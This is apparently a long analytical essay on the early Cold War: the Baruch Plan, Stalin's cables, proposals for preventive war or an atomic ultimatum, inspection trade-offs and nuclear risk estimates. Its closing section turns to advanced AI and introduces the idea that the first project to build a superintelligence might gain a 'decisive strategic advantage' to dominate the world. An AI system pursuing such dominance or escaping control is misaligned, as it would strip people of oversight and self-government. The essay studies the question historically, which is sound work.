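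Some senior officers thought waiting was the greater danger. After the April 1950 conference, General George Kenney (1950) wrote to Vandenberg that almost everyone there seemed to have concluded that the United States would lose Europe, very probably including Britain, if it waited for Russia to strike. He called the Offtackle war plan "decidedly unrealistic". Kenney's argument for striking first is better than the promise of a quick victory, because it requires only that a later war would go worse. But he still had to explain how attacking first would keep the Soviet army out of Western Europe. Harmon's committee had found that even a perfectly delivered bombing campaign would not stop that army's first advance, and the smaller atomic weapons that might have stopped it were not ready in 1950.

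The other two aims did not become much easier. The Soviet Union now had bombs to hide as well as atomic plants, and lasting inspection still required control of the country on the ground.

### What would settle the matter

Historians could still test some of these judgments. They could compare Trojan's aiming points with the true locations of Soviet reactors, laboratories and uranium mines, and count how many a perfect attack would have hit. Soviet military records should show how much fuel the army in Germany had in 1948 and 1949, which Harmon's committee did not know. Records of Soviet radar and fighters would help to show whether Vandenberg or Denfeld was right.

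An attack in 1949 would look much more likely to have succeeded if most of the atomic sites turned out to be in the target areas and the Soviet army turned out to have too little fuel to reach the Rhine. Soviet morale matters as much as fuel, but no archive can show whether people would have fought on after losing Moscow and Leningrad.

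## Would Moscow have yielded or agreed?

Russell's ultimatum could succeed only if Stalin yielded, and the Baruch Plan only if he agreed. In 1946 Western governments had to guess what he would do. Historians now have some of his cables and a good deal of testimony from people who worked for him, which suggest that he wanted his own bomb whatever the United States offered. They are less clear about what he would have done if the United States had openly threatened him with war.

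### The cables of late 1946

The most direct evidence is a set of cables between Stalin and Molotov, most of them from the last three months of 1946. Holloway presented them in 2020 in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Molotov was at the United Nations in New York, and Stalin, who used the name Druzhkov, was in Sochi.

At that point the Soviet Union was still proposing to ban the bomb first and discuss control later. On 12 October Skobeltsyn, a physicist advising the Soviet delegation, complained to Molotov that the delegation was conducting a "passive defense" and seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary.

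In *Cable No. 198, Molotov to Druzhkov [Stalin]* (1946), sent on 7 November, Molotov reported that the American press was "bombarding" the Soviet plan because it did not mention international control. He suggested adding a permanent control system under the Security Council, with special inspection bodies for atomic energy and ordinary arms. He noted that the Soviet side would then have to make more specific proposals.

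Stalin agreed two days later. In *Incoming Cable No. 2030, Druzhkov [Stalin] to Cde. Molotov* (1946), he wrote that control of the atomic ban "can and should be constant", but that control of other arms should stop once countries had reduced them, since after that it was "not to our advantage". He also preferred to attach the Americans' proposal on control to the Soviet one, so that the combined proposal could be called Russian-American. On 27 November Stalin approved a plan for two commissions, a permanent one for atomic energy and a temporary one for other arms, on the understanding that nobody would draw attention to the second being temporary.

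Within a few weeks, the Soviet Union had moved from offering no control body to offering a permanent one with inspectors. This was a real change, but Molotov's stated reason for it was bad publicity. In these messages, neither Molotov nor Stalin discussed what the inspectors could see, whether they could search for hidden plants, or what would happen to the Soviet bomb programme. In the same cable, Stalin approved instructions, for internal use only, on using the veto, and wanted Soviet speakers to stress that their country had never misused it.

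Stalin preferred permanent inspection for atomic energy, even though it could have ended his own programme. He may have expected the inspection to be weak, or the proposal to fail. Inspectors who counted his divisions would have been a more immediate problem, because the army was his main advantage over the West.

Holloway concludes that Stalin and Molotov followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. They wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense for them to attack the American plan and offer a coherent alternative.

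Gromyko, who had presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". He added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Gromyko knew the negotiations as well as anyone, but he was speaking from memory. His second remark leaves open whether Stalin might have behaved differently if he had believed the Americans would disarm.

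Holloway doubts that Moscow would have yielded or agreed. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), a summary of his book on the Soviet programme, reports his view that the American monopoly worried Stalin more than the bomb itself did, and that Stalin saw a Soviet bomb as the obvious solution. Even if the United States had destroyed its bombs, it would still have known how to make more, and the Soviet Union would not.

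Stalin's spending on the atomic programme is also hard to explain if he expected to stop it. In January 1946, five months before Baruch's speech, he told Igor Kurchatov, the programme's scientific director, to work "on a Russian scale" and spare no expense, even though the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the west of the country. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, many of them miners in Eastern Europe, according to *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018).

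### Iran and Berlin

Nobody sent Stalin an atomic ultimatum, so historians judge his likely reaction from his behavior in other disputes during the American monopoly. According to Holloway, Stalin's priorities were to build a bomb quickly and, in the meantime, to show that the Americans could not intimidate him. He accused even Molotov of being too soft, and he told the journalist Alexander Werth in 1946 that atomic bombs were for frightening "people with weak nerves".

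Stalin could safely say this because he saw the United States sending its army home and thought the next great war was twenty or thirty years away. He also had some idea of how few bombs the Americans had. Carnegie Quarterly credits this knowledge to Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union inside the Manhattan Project. Fuchs left the American programme in 1946, so he is unlikely to have known how many bombs there were in 1948, but he knew enough about production to show that the stockpile was small.

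Iran is the most cited example of a successful threat. Britain and the Soviet Union had stationed troops there under a treaty that required them to leave within six months of the war's end. In November 1945 the United States proposed that all foreign troops leave by 1 January. The Soviet government refused, and its army stopped Iranian forces from moving against an uprising in the northern province of Azerbaijan, according to the diplomatic record in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter II*. Soviet troops stayed past the treaty's deadline of 2 March 1946 and left in May.

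From 1952 on, Truman claimed that he had forced Soviet troops out of Iran with an ultimatum. Thorpe (1978), in *Truman's Ultimatum to Stalin on the 1946 Azerbaijan Crisis*, called this a myth that Truman had created and scholars had repeated. If Thorpe is right, the crisis is not evidence that Stalin yielded to ultimatums.

Stalin explained the withdrawal on 8 May to Jafar Pishevari, who led the Soviet-backed government in Azerbaijan. In *Letter, I. V. Stalin to Cde. Pishevari* (1946), he wrote that Iran was not in a deep revolutionary crisis, and that Pishevari should get what concessions he could from the Iranian prime minister. He also wrote that Soviet troops in Iran gave the British and Americans an excuse to keep their own troops in other countries. The letter does not rule out that the Americans had frightened Stalin, since he would not have wanted to admit this to an ally he was abandoning.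 But he had other reasons to leave, including an Iranian promise of oil, which Iran's parliament later rejected.

Stalin created the Berlin crisis by cutting the land routes to the city in June 1948, more than a year before he had a bomb. Truman moved B-29s to Europe, and Western aircraft supplied the city. Soviet pilots harassed the supply planes but did not shoot them down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted. Holloway sees this as typical of Stalin, who was willing to raise tension but not to go to war. The blockade did him considerable harm because it helped to bring about the North Atlantic alliance.

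The American atomic monopoly did not stop Stalin from blockading Berlin. It may have stopped him from firing on the airlift, but he had other reasons to avoid a war, such as his country's exhaustion. He also had reasons to lift the blockade that had little to do with the bomb. The airlift was working, and Western countries had cut off trade with the Soviet zone of Germany.

### Cautious or stubborn?

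Historians disagree about the bomb's effect on Stalin partly because they look at different decisions. The evidence that it made him cautious is mostly that he held back from acts such as shooting down transport planes, while the evidence that it made him stubborn comes from negotiations, where refusing carried little risk of war. In the American Experience interview *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway says the bombing made Stalin more difficult to deal with.

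Historians also disagree about how frightened Stalin was. Holloway thinks he saw no immediate danger of attack. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, according to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of their book on the bomb and the Cold War, describe him as sure that the Americans meant to use their new weapon against Russia and defeat socialism. If they are right, Stalin was already resisting a threat he took seriously, which counts against Russell's view. If Holloway is right, Stalin had not yet been tested by a threat he thought immediate.

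Holloway concludes, according to Kirkus Reviews, that Stalin's stubbornness made Washington more careful about exploiting its atomic monopoly, but also ended cooperation between the wartime allies sooner than Stalin may have expected.

Under an explicit ultimatum, Stalin would have had to believe that refusal meant war, as he never had to over Iran or Berlin. He wanted to avoid war, so this would have given him more reason to yield. But he would also have had to give up far more. He could leave Iran or lift the Berlin blockade without endangering his government, while Russell wanted him to give up the bomb and admit foreign inspectors for good. And he would have had to do so in public, which Kennan thought could make it impossible for a government to yield.

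During the Korean War, as the United States rearmed, Stalin began to think that war might come as early as 1954. He responded by approving a large expansion of the East European armies. This is some evidence that threats would not have frightened him into disarming, though he might have acted differently in 1947, before he had atomic bombs.

Stalin could also have pretended to give in by accepting the treaty in principle, arguing for a year about where inspectors might go, and continuing to work. The cables of November 1946 show that he was willing to adopt American language for effect. The earlier comparison of an ultimatum with an attack assumed an even chance that Moscow would yield, and only a 5 per cent chance of a later war if it did. If Moscow were often only pretending to yield, and that 5 per cent rose to 30, the chance of a later war needed to justify a threat would double from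 12.5 to 25 per cent. The ultimatum would then be worse than an attack without warning, for which the threshold was 20 per cent.

Russell therefore seems to have been much too confident when he called Soviet agreement "highly probable" in early 1948. A paper agreement was quite possible, but one that stopped the Soviet programme was probably less likely than a refusal.

### The monitoring trade-off

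Stalin's wish for a bomb may not have been the only obstacle to an agreement. Any inspection good enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem has prevented most arms control, even though limits would save both rivals money. A state can remove the fear of cheating by letting inspectors in, so that fear alone cannot explain why agreements are rare. But the inspectors also learn things that would help in a war. A deal therefore has to let them see enough to catch cheating without putting the inspected state in danger, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

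They prove this in a model where one state may arm and another may monitor it. A simplified version of their condition shows how it works. Let d be the chance that cheating comes to light. Let S be the surplus from the deal, meaning what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, after each has received at least as much as it could get by breaking the deal. Let G be what the first state expects to gain by cheating. The deal can last only if

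d·S ≥ G.

More inspection raises d. But it can also lower S, because the monitoring state would do better in a war once it knew where everything was, so it would take a larger share to keep that state from attacking. In the table, which uses invented numbers, G is 20.

| Inspection | Chance of catching cheating (d) | Surplus from the deal (S) | d·S |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 50 | 10 |
| Partial | 0.5 | 35 | 17.5 |
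| Full | 0.9 | 15 | 13.5 |

None of these deals works, because the state cheats if there is little inspection and becomes too easy to attack if there is full inspection. If full inspection revealed less of military value and left S at 40, d·S would be 36 and a deal would be possible.

Inspection posed an unusually severe problem for Moscow in 1946. A survey of mines and plants would probably have led inspectors to Sarov and the Urals, revealing targets that American planners could not find, while the United States still had its bombs. Soviet inspectors in Tennessee would have been looking at plants that no Soviet bomber could reach, though the Americans did have reason to hide how few bombs they had.

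Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without Moscow seeing it as a threat to its existence.

Most of the direct evidence that governments thought this way comes from later years. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA estimate that more thorough inspection would make Soviet concealment harder but also expose more American secrets. They also cite a 1963 American paper that described the main Soviet worry as military, because access to Soviet territory might give the United States more targets for a strike on Soviet forces.

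Iraq in the 1990s shows that the fear can be reasonable. Saddam Hussein blocked the most intrusive inspections after he had stopped making banned weapons. The CIA had placed people in the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the sites inspectors needed to see included the palaces where he lived.

But the trade-off is not fixed. In the 1980s the United States first demanded the right to inspect Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept such inspections on its own territory. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet factory, for instance, the Americans could use a sensor that identified banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. Nobody made a comparable effort in 1946, when the technology was also much poorer.

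The trade-off also may not have been what stopped Stalin. If fear of an attack was the main obstacle, he should have been willing to open the country once the American bombs were gone. Gromyko's plan would have removed them first, yet the inspection Moscow proposed in 1947 to go with it covered little beyond declared plants. This suggests Stalin's secrecy and his desire for a bomb would have been serious obstacles even without an American threat.

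### Many causes or a missed chance?

Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several causes would have been enough to produce the failure. They list the trade-off over monitoring, the difficulty of finding fair stages, Stalin's commitment to the bomb and growing hostility between the two countries. Support in Washington was also weak. Many officials thought they needed the bomb to defend Europe and were not very worried about an arms race, because they expected to win it. In 1948 Groves compared Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile.

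They do not think that better policymaking would have been enough. They suggest that control could have succeeded only in a very different world, for instance if:

- the Soviet Union had accepted a junior place in the world, perhaps because Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945;
- the two countries had had fewer conflicting interests in Europe and Asia;
- they had been equal in both atomic and conventional forces, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier to find;
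- their leaders had cared far more about the long term or the danger of an arms race;
- the United States had stopped the Soviet programme by a successful attack or by coercion.

The last item is what supporters of an attack or ultimatum wanted, and Zaidi and Dafoe consider it no more likely than the rest. The first has some support in later research. According to the New Books Network's summary, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds that uncertainty after a change of leader can open the way to arms control. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors eventually joined the negotiations that founded the International Atomic Energy Agency. But they also kept building hydrogen bombs, so his death in 1945 might have produced a friendlier government that still wanted the bomb.

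The opposing view is that the United States never made a serious attempt to reach an agreement. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the two governments held no talks about what the bomb meant for them, apart from arranging the UN commission. When talks began, the Americans offered no halt in production and no dates for giving up their bombs. The Soviet position on inspection shifted that autumn in response to press criticism alone, so it might have shifted further in return for real concessions.

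Holloway began his research sympathetic to this view, which he associates with Bohr, but later gave it up. He now finds it very hard to believe that Stalin would have seen the bomb as a common danger. He still thinks Truman should have told Stalin plainly about the bomb at Potsdam and proposed talks, because that might have reduced the suspicion that followed. But he admits Stalin might have taken even this as a threat.

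No one in Moscow could argue for international control as Stimson had in Washington. The physicist Peter Kapitsa told Molotov that treating atomic energy only as a means of destruction was as absurd as valuing electricity mainly for the electric chair. Kapitsa also complained to Stalin about Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the bomb project, and was off the project by mid-1946.

Zaidi and Dafoe have the stronger argument about the bomb itself. Stalin had ordered the crash programme ten months before Baruch spoke, and no known document shows him considering a halt. Earlier talks and fairer terms might still have achieved something smaller, such as reducing mistrust or arranging a limited exchange of inspectors. Trying carried little risk for the Americans, so the poor odds do not justify offering so few concessions.

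### Evidence that could change the picture

In 1994, Holloway wrote in the Cold War International History Project Bulletin that the most important collections on Stalin's nuclear policy were closed to researchers. Russia has since released a great deal of material. In 2018 he said that the new material would change some details of his account but not the basic story.

The committee that ran the Soviet bomb project apparently helped write the instructions for the UN delegation, so its files are a good place to look for evidence of whether Moscow would have agreed. Soviet consent would look much more plausible if the files included a plan to slow the programme after a treaty passed, or a list of secret sites that Moscow was prepared to open while the Americans still had bombs. Orders to hide plants from future inspectors would make it look less plausible.

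Evidence about an ultimatum is harder to find, because there was no Soviet reply to one. Historians could look for Soviet intelligence reports on Western talk of preventive war, and for anything Stalin wrote on them. Stalin's private reaction to Matthews's Boston speech of August 1950 might be better evidence of how he would have taken Russell's threat than Iran or Berlin.

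## Which future was worse: a rival with the bomb or an order imposed by force?

If Stalin would have rejected a treaty and defied a threat, the United States had to choose between living with a Soviet bomb and fighting a war to prevent one. People who recommended war expected an atomic arms race to end in something far worse than the war they proposed. Their opponents worried more about the years after a victory, when Americans would have to police a ruined and hostile country for as long as anyone knew how to make a bomb.

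### The forecast of war

Russell thought great wars would continue until a single government had a monopoly on the most powerful weapons. Others expected the bomb to prevent such wars. In a 1945 memorandum, the economist Jacob Viner called it "a war deterrent, a peace-making force", because a country that used it against another atomic power would suffer atomic attack in return. The New York Review of Books credits him with the first use of "deterrent" in this sense.

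Bernard Brodie, then at Yale, reached the same view that year. Oppenheimer had called the bomb a weapon of aggression, surprise and terror. Brodie replied that an aggressor that had to expect retaliation would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. According to Zellen's *Bernard Brodie and the Bomb* (2015), supporters of world government reacted bitterly and opposed publishing his paper. It came out anyway in 1946, in a book where Brodie also wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces must now be to avert wars (*Brodie and the Bomb*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

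Lackey thinks Russell's failure to consider stable deterrence, even as late as 1959, was a serious gap in his work. Russell's argument for an early one-sided war depends on a later two-sided war being the only alternative.

So far Viner and Brodie have been right. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. But a single run of years without nuclear war is weak evidence of how dangerous those years were. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, compares each year to the toss of a coin that may be heavily weighted, with heads meaning nuclear war. A long row of tails shows that heads is unlikely, but not how unlikely.

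If the chance of nuclear war had been 10 per cent a year, the chance of getting from 1949 to 2026 without one would have been about 1 in 3,000. At 3 per cent a year it would have been about 1 in 10, at 1 per cent 46 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent 93 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against those who thought it was nearly certain within a decade or two. It does little to help us choose between an annual risk of 1 per cent and one of 0.1 per cent, because it was only about twice as likely under the lower figure.

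The risk also changed over time. Lackey dates relatively stable deterrence to the late 1960s, when each side could retaliate even after a surprise attack. In the 1950s, both relied on bombers that an enemy might destroy on the ground. A planner in 1948 could not have known that the two countries would survive that period, or that missile submarines would later make a surprise attack much less attractive.

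### Two near misses

On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to make it surface. The Americans did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, said decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started and ordered the crew to get the torpedo ready. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59. Some other veterans of the mission doubt that Savitsky came so close to firing.

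In the second incident, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning centre reported the launch of an American missile, followed by four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He could not be sure, but he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

Both incidents could have gone much worse with a different officer on duty, but neither was certain to lead to war. Kennedy might not have attacked the Soviet Union even if an American ship had been destroyed at sea. Petrov's superiors would probably have waited for ground radar, which would have shown nothing.

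The number of near misses cannot settle which future was worse, because the risk of war also depends on how often such incidents escalate. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) lists 60 incidents that might have turned into nuclear war, or about 0.8 a year since 1945. If one such incident in a hundred leads to war, the risk is about 0.8 per cent a year. If one in a thousand does, it is about 0.08 per cent. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, since none of the 60 led to nuclear war.

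### The yearly risk

Hellman tried to estimate the risk by breaking it into parts. *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009) describes his calculation, which covers only crises over Cuba. He looked at three events that could have started one: the American missiles placed in Turkey from 1961, a threat to renew the blockade of Cuba in the 1980s, and American plans for missile defences in eastern Europe. From these he estimated that:

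- such events happen at a rate of 6 per cent a year;
- a third of them lead to a major crisis;
- between 10 and 50 per cent of major crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon.

Multiplying the three figures gives a yearly risk of between 0.2 and 1 per cent. The third figure matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Hellman based it partly on the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even, but one crisis is a very small sample. The calculation also leaves out Berlin, Korea and every other place where the two countries might have fought, so the total risk could have been higher.

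Another approach is to ask forecasters and experts. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent, or roughly 0.26 and 0.05 per cent a year. Experts may tend to guess high. In a 2005 survey that Williams and colleagues cite, the median specialist saw a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none came. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia* combines several kinds of evidence to estimate a chance of about 0.38 per cent a year for those two countries.

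The table converts each estimate into p, the chance of the later war if the United States waits. It gives p for the Soviet Union's years as a nuclear power and for the whole period since its first test.

| Estimate | Yearly risk | p for 1949–1991 | p for 1949–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 0.05% | 2% | 4% |
| Crises over Cuba, low end | 0.2% | 8% | 14% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.26% | 10% | 18% |
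| Rethink Priorities | 0.38% | 15% | 25% |
| Crises over Cuba, high end | 1% | 34% | 54% |

These estimates cover different events, and most concern the present, so they are only a rough guide to the Cold War. In the earlier example, an attack killed fewer people than waiting if p was above 20 per cent. Only the highest estimate passes that mark by 1991, and only the top two pass it by 2026. None comes near the certainty that Anderson and Burnham assumed. But nobody can rule out a chance of one in three, which would have been a terrible risk to accept.

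### What refusal cost

The world had about 236 atomic bombs at the end of 1949, nearly all of them American. By the mid-1980s it had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons, many of them hydrogen bombs. That growth was a drawback of letting the American monopoly end, because it would have made a later war much worse than most people had imagined in 1947.

If the later war would have killed 500 million people instead of 100 million, the threshold for attacking falls from 20 to 12 per cent, assuming 10 million deaths in an early war and a one in ten chance of the later war despite it. The larger the later war, the less the early deaths affect the comparison, and the more it depends on whether p, the chance of a later war without an attack, is greater than r, the chance after one. For someone who thinks a nuclear war could end civilisation, the main question is therefore whether an attack in the 1940s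 would have made such a war less likely over the following decades.

The bomb also spread. Britain tested one in 1952, France in 1960 and China, with early Soviet help, in 1964. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea followed. Williams and colleagues found that experts now divide the risk of catastrophe fairly evenly among five rivalries, only one of which is between Russia and NATO. The others are between China and the United States, India and Pakistan, Israel and Iran, and the two Koreas and their allies. The median expert thought that an Iranian bomb would raise the total risk by half.

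Defeating the Soviet Union might have slowed this spread, especially to China and North Korea. It would not have stopped Britain, which decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb after Congress had cut off atomic cooperation. Stopping every country on the list would have required the United States to keep policing everyone, including its allies.

Supporters of war could also point to the people of Eastern Europe, who lived under Soviet-backed dictatorships until 1989. They suffered greatly, but Soviet armies had taken control of the region before Moscow had a bomb.

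### The order after victory

Russell did think about what would come after the war. In his October 1945 article, quoted in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, he wrote that the confederation would be "invincible" once Russia had joined it or been defeated, because a few atomic bombs would quickly end any later war. He seems to have expected acceptance to come more slowly than military supremacy, since in 1948 he spoke of re-educating the Russians over thirty years.

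Germany and Japan are the best evidence for his hope, because they show that an imposed order can win consent. Both fought the United States until they were in ruins, and within about ten years both were democracies and American allies.

But Germany and Japan had started their wars and lost them completely, and fear of the Soviet Union soon gave both a reason to want American troops around. In Japan the emperor told his people to accept defeat, and much of the civil service stayed at work. After an unprovoked American attack, a US governor in Moscow could not have counted on similar help. Harmon's committee expected bombing to unite most Soviet citizens against the United States, even in a war their own government had begun.

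The Soviet Union would also have taken more troops to occupy than Japan did. The United States had about 350,000 troops in Japan at the end of 1945, or roughly five for every thousand Japanese. At that rate it would have needed about a million to occupy the Soviet Union, and the whole American army had only about 550,000 in 1948. Some Soviet minorities might have welcomed the occupiers, since partisans in western Ukraine and the Baltic republics were still fighting Soviet rule. But those partisans held out for years against a police force that was willing to deport whole villages, which suggests that Russians could also have resisted a more restrained occupier for years.

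Russell would not have needed an occupation if inspectors alone could have kept a defeated country disarmed. The Allies tried that with Germany after the First World War. Their inspectors worked there from 1920 to 1927, while the Germans hid weapons and arranged to train pilots secretly in the Soviet Union. In 1935 Hitler announced that he was rearming. Britain and France could still have stopped him, but they no longer had the will. Supporters of preventive war cited the 1930s as evidence of the danger of waiting, but the decade also shows how imposed disarmament can fail when the winners get tired of enforcing it.

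In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone says that in the vast majority of cases, countries that fought a preventive war created the greater danger they had feared, because the other side wanted revenge. His argument is strongest against a quick strike on atomic plants, which would have left the Soviet government in power. It is weaker against total defeat and occupation, though that would have required a much larger war.

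### Who restrains the enforcer?

The United States would also have had to enforce a monopoly repeatedly. A University of Maryland study for the Office of Net Assessment uses the Roman Empire as its example of peace through domination, and notes that Rome kept this peace by constantly attacking supposed threats until none remained. The United States would have had to deal with every country that could build a reactor. It would have had to threaten Britain, or else exempt its friends and soon have several atomic powers to manage.

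Russell wanted a democratic confederation to do the enforcing, but Americans were about 6 per cent of the world's population in the late 1940s. If representation had been proportional to population, other countries could have outvoted them on everything, including the use of the bombs the Americans had handed over, and there is little sign that Congress would have agreed to that. If the Americans had kept control, their courts and elections might have restrained the world government somewhat, but those institutions were accountable to Americans, and the Russians and most other people could not have voted the government out.

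Allies were another difficulty. The Maryland study suggests that other countries are more likely to tolerate a power that strikes first if it serves the general good (its example is the British Empire), and less likely if it remakes the societies it takes over, as the Soviet Union did. Lasting atomic control would have required opening up Soviet society and perhaps replacing its government, so even well-meaning Americans would have had to remake much of the country.

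Many Europeans would have opposed a preventive war from the start. In November 1946 more than a quarter of French voters chose the Communists, and in April 1948 an alliance of Communists and Socialists won 31 per cent of the vote in Italy. NSC-68 predicted that doubts about such a war would be strongest in the countries whose help the United States would need afterwards. Those countries' governments had not agreed to one, and several might have fallen because of it.

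### Brodie on total solutions

Despite these difficulties, the idea attracted many capable people. Brodie examined why in a June 1953 working paper at RAND, a research institute that advised the Air Force. Zellen traces much of "The Wish for Total Solutions", a chapter in Brodie's book *Strategy in the Missile Age* (1959), to that paper. The chapter covers preventive war, pre-emptive attack and massive retaliation, all of which promised to replace a long, expensive and frightening problem with one decisive act or threat.

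Brodie found this reasoning odd. In a passage quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Brodie Wonkathon* (2012), he objects to taking an "infinitely drastic and terrible course" now mainly because "we or our heirs would be too stupid" to handle the problem later. Supporters of an attack also had to assume that present leaders would bomb, conquer and govern a sixth of the world's land without serious mistakes, even though they expected future leaders to blunder into war.

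He blamed a surviving romanticism in defence policy that "exalts strong action over negotiation, boldness over caution, and feeling over reflection". He also thought that a president would need almost boundless conviction to order such a war, and that the public would support really bold action only when it was very angry or very frightened. If so, a preventive war would probably have come after some humiliation, when judgment was worst, rather than on the date that a calm calculation recommended.

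One could reasonably reply to Brodie that a future war might not require anyone to be stupid. Savitsky was hot, exhausted and out of touch with Moscow, and Petrov was looking at a faulty screen. Brodie knew that his own preference was uncomfortable too. Rejecting preventive war left the United States relying on deterrence, which had to work every time, and he admitted that there was something almost unreal about a force that must always be ready and never be used.

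### Law and just war

A preventive war would have broken rules that the United States had helped to write. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans both the threat and the use of force against another country's territory or independence, so it covered Russell's proposed ultimatum as well as Anderson's proposed attack. The main exceptions were self-defence against an armed attack and action approved by the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

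The Charter allowed a country to be held down by force in some cases. According to the Maryland study, Articles 53 and 107 permitted the wartime allies to resume hostilities against the former Axis countries. But those countries had already started a war and lost it.

In 1946 the Nuremberg tribunal called starting a war of aggression "the supreme international crime". It held that preventive action on foreign soil required an "instant and overwhelming necessity for self-defence", a standard the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster had set out a century earlier in a dispute with Britain. A forecast that the Soviet Union would have a bomb in a few years could not meet that standard, so an attack would have been the same crime the United States had just helped to convict German leaders of. Critics can fairly call the court hypocritical, since one of its judges came from the Soviet Union,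 which had invaded Poland and Finland in 1939, but that does little to strengthen the case for an attack.

The philosopher Michael Walzer is more permissive than the tribunal. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he defends Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt. He thinks a country may strike first when an enemy clearly intends to injure it and is actively preparing to, and when waiting would greatly increase the risk. Supporters of an attack on the Soviet Union could have claimed that Moscow was making preparations and that waiting was dangerous. They would have had more trouble showing intent, because Walzer does not count general hostility or boasting as proof of it. He also rejects war to stop a rival from growing stronger, because the balance of power is always shifting and allowing such wars would justify endless fighting.

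Supporters could answer that rules for ordinary wars should not bind a government when civilisation is at stake. Walzer accepts a version of this, arguing that a government may do normally forbidden things in a "supreme emergency", when the danger is both horrifying and imminent. He thinks Britain was in one when it began bombing German cities and a Nazi victory seemed close. In 1947 the danger of a Soviet bomb was horrifying but years away.

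Imminence may not be the right test for atomic weapons, because once a Soviet atomic attack was imminent, an American strike might have come too late to prevent it. This is a serious argument that the older rules do not fully address.

A government that waits until an attack is imminent before striking first learns whether the enemy means to attack at all. If the United States had made an exception to that rule and struck the Soviet Union, it would have killed millions of people because of a forecast that later turned out to be much too confident. The Soviet government could have claimed the same exception with better reason, since the country it feared already had the bomb.

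The United States was still morally compromised after refusing preventive war, because it relied on deterrence. Walzer thinks deterrence is immoral because it rests on a threat to kill civilians, and he accepts it only because the emergency never ends. Deterrence differs from preventive war in that its threat may never have to be carried out.

### Would force have been enough?

People who called an imposed order illegitimate could mean that it was wrong or that it would not last. The legal arguments, Walzer's conditions and Truman's remark that Americans "are not made that way" concern what a government may do to people who have not attacked it, and they would apply even if the occupation had gone perfectly. Harmon's committee, Silverstone and NSC-68 mostly made predictions about resistance, revenge and allies. Their objections would be much weaker if force alone could have kept a resentful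 country disarmed. The lack of a Russian vote supports both kinds of objection, since it is unfair to the Russians and gives them a reason to resist.

The Soviet Union's control of Eastern Europe, which few people there had freely chosen, is a useful test of the predictions. Moscow sent tanks into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and its control lasted for over forty years. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev declined to use force again, and Soviet control collapsed within months. So an order without much consent can last for decades, but only while the enforcer is willing to keep using force. Atomic control would have had to last much longer, because the knowledge of how to build a bomb does not go away.

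A last calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that waiting carries a 0.5 per cent yearly risk of nuclear war, so that p over 77 years is 32 per cent. Suppose also that an attack succeeds, but that enforcement has a 2 per cent yearly chance of collapsing, which would restore the rivalry and its yearly risk of war. Then r, the risk of a later war despite the attack, is about 16 per cent. If the early war kills 10 million people and the later one 100 million, attacking is better when p is above about 26 per cent, so here it is slightly better than waiting.

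If the defeated country wants revenge, and the yearly risk after a collapse is 1 per cent instead of 0.5 per cent, r rises to 29 per cent and the threshold to 39 per cent, so waiting is better. Even without any desire for revenge, waiting is better if the early war and the occupation kill 20 million people instead of 10 million. That seems quite possible, since the war would probably have begun with the Soviet army marching across Western Europe.

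## What the episode suggests for advanced AI

Writers on AI have drawn on this history since at least 2014, mostly to ask what a country should do if it expects to build something far more powerful than anything its rivals have. Some have named their proposals after the Baruch Plan. Others would enforce limits on AI with threats that look much like Russell's.

### Would a leader use its advantage?

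The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the comparison with advanced AI well known in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people at nearly everything. He thought the first project to build one might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world, and he asked whether the project would use that advantage.

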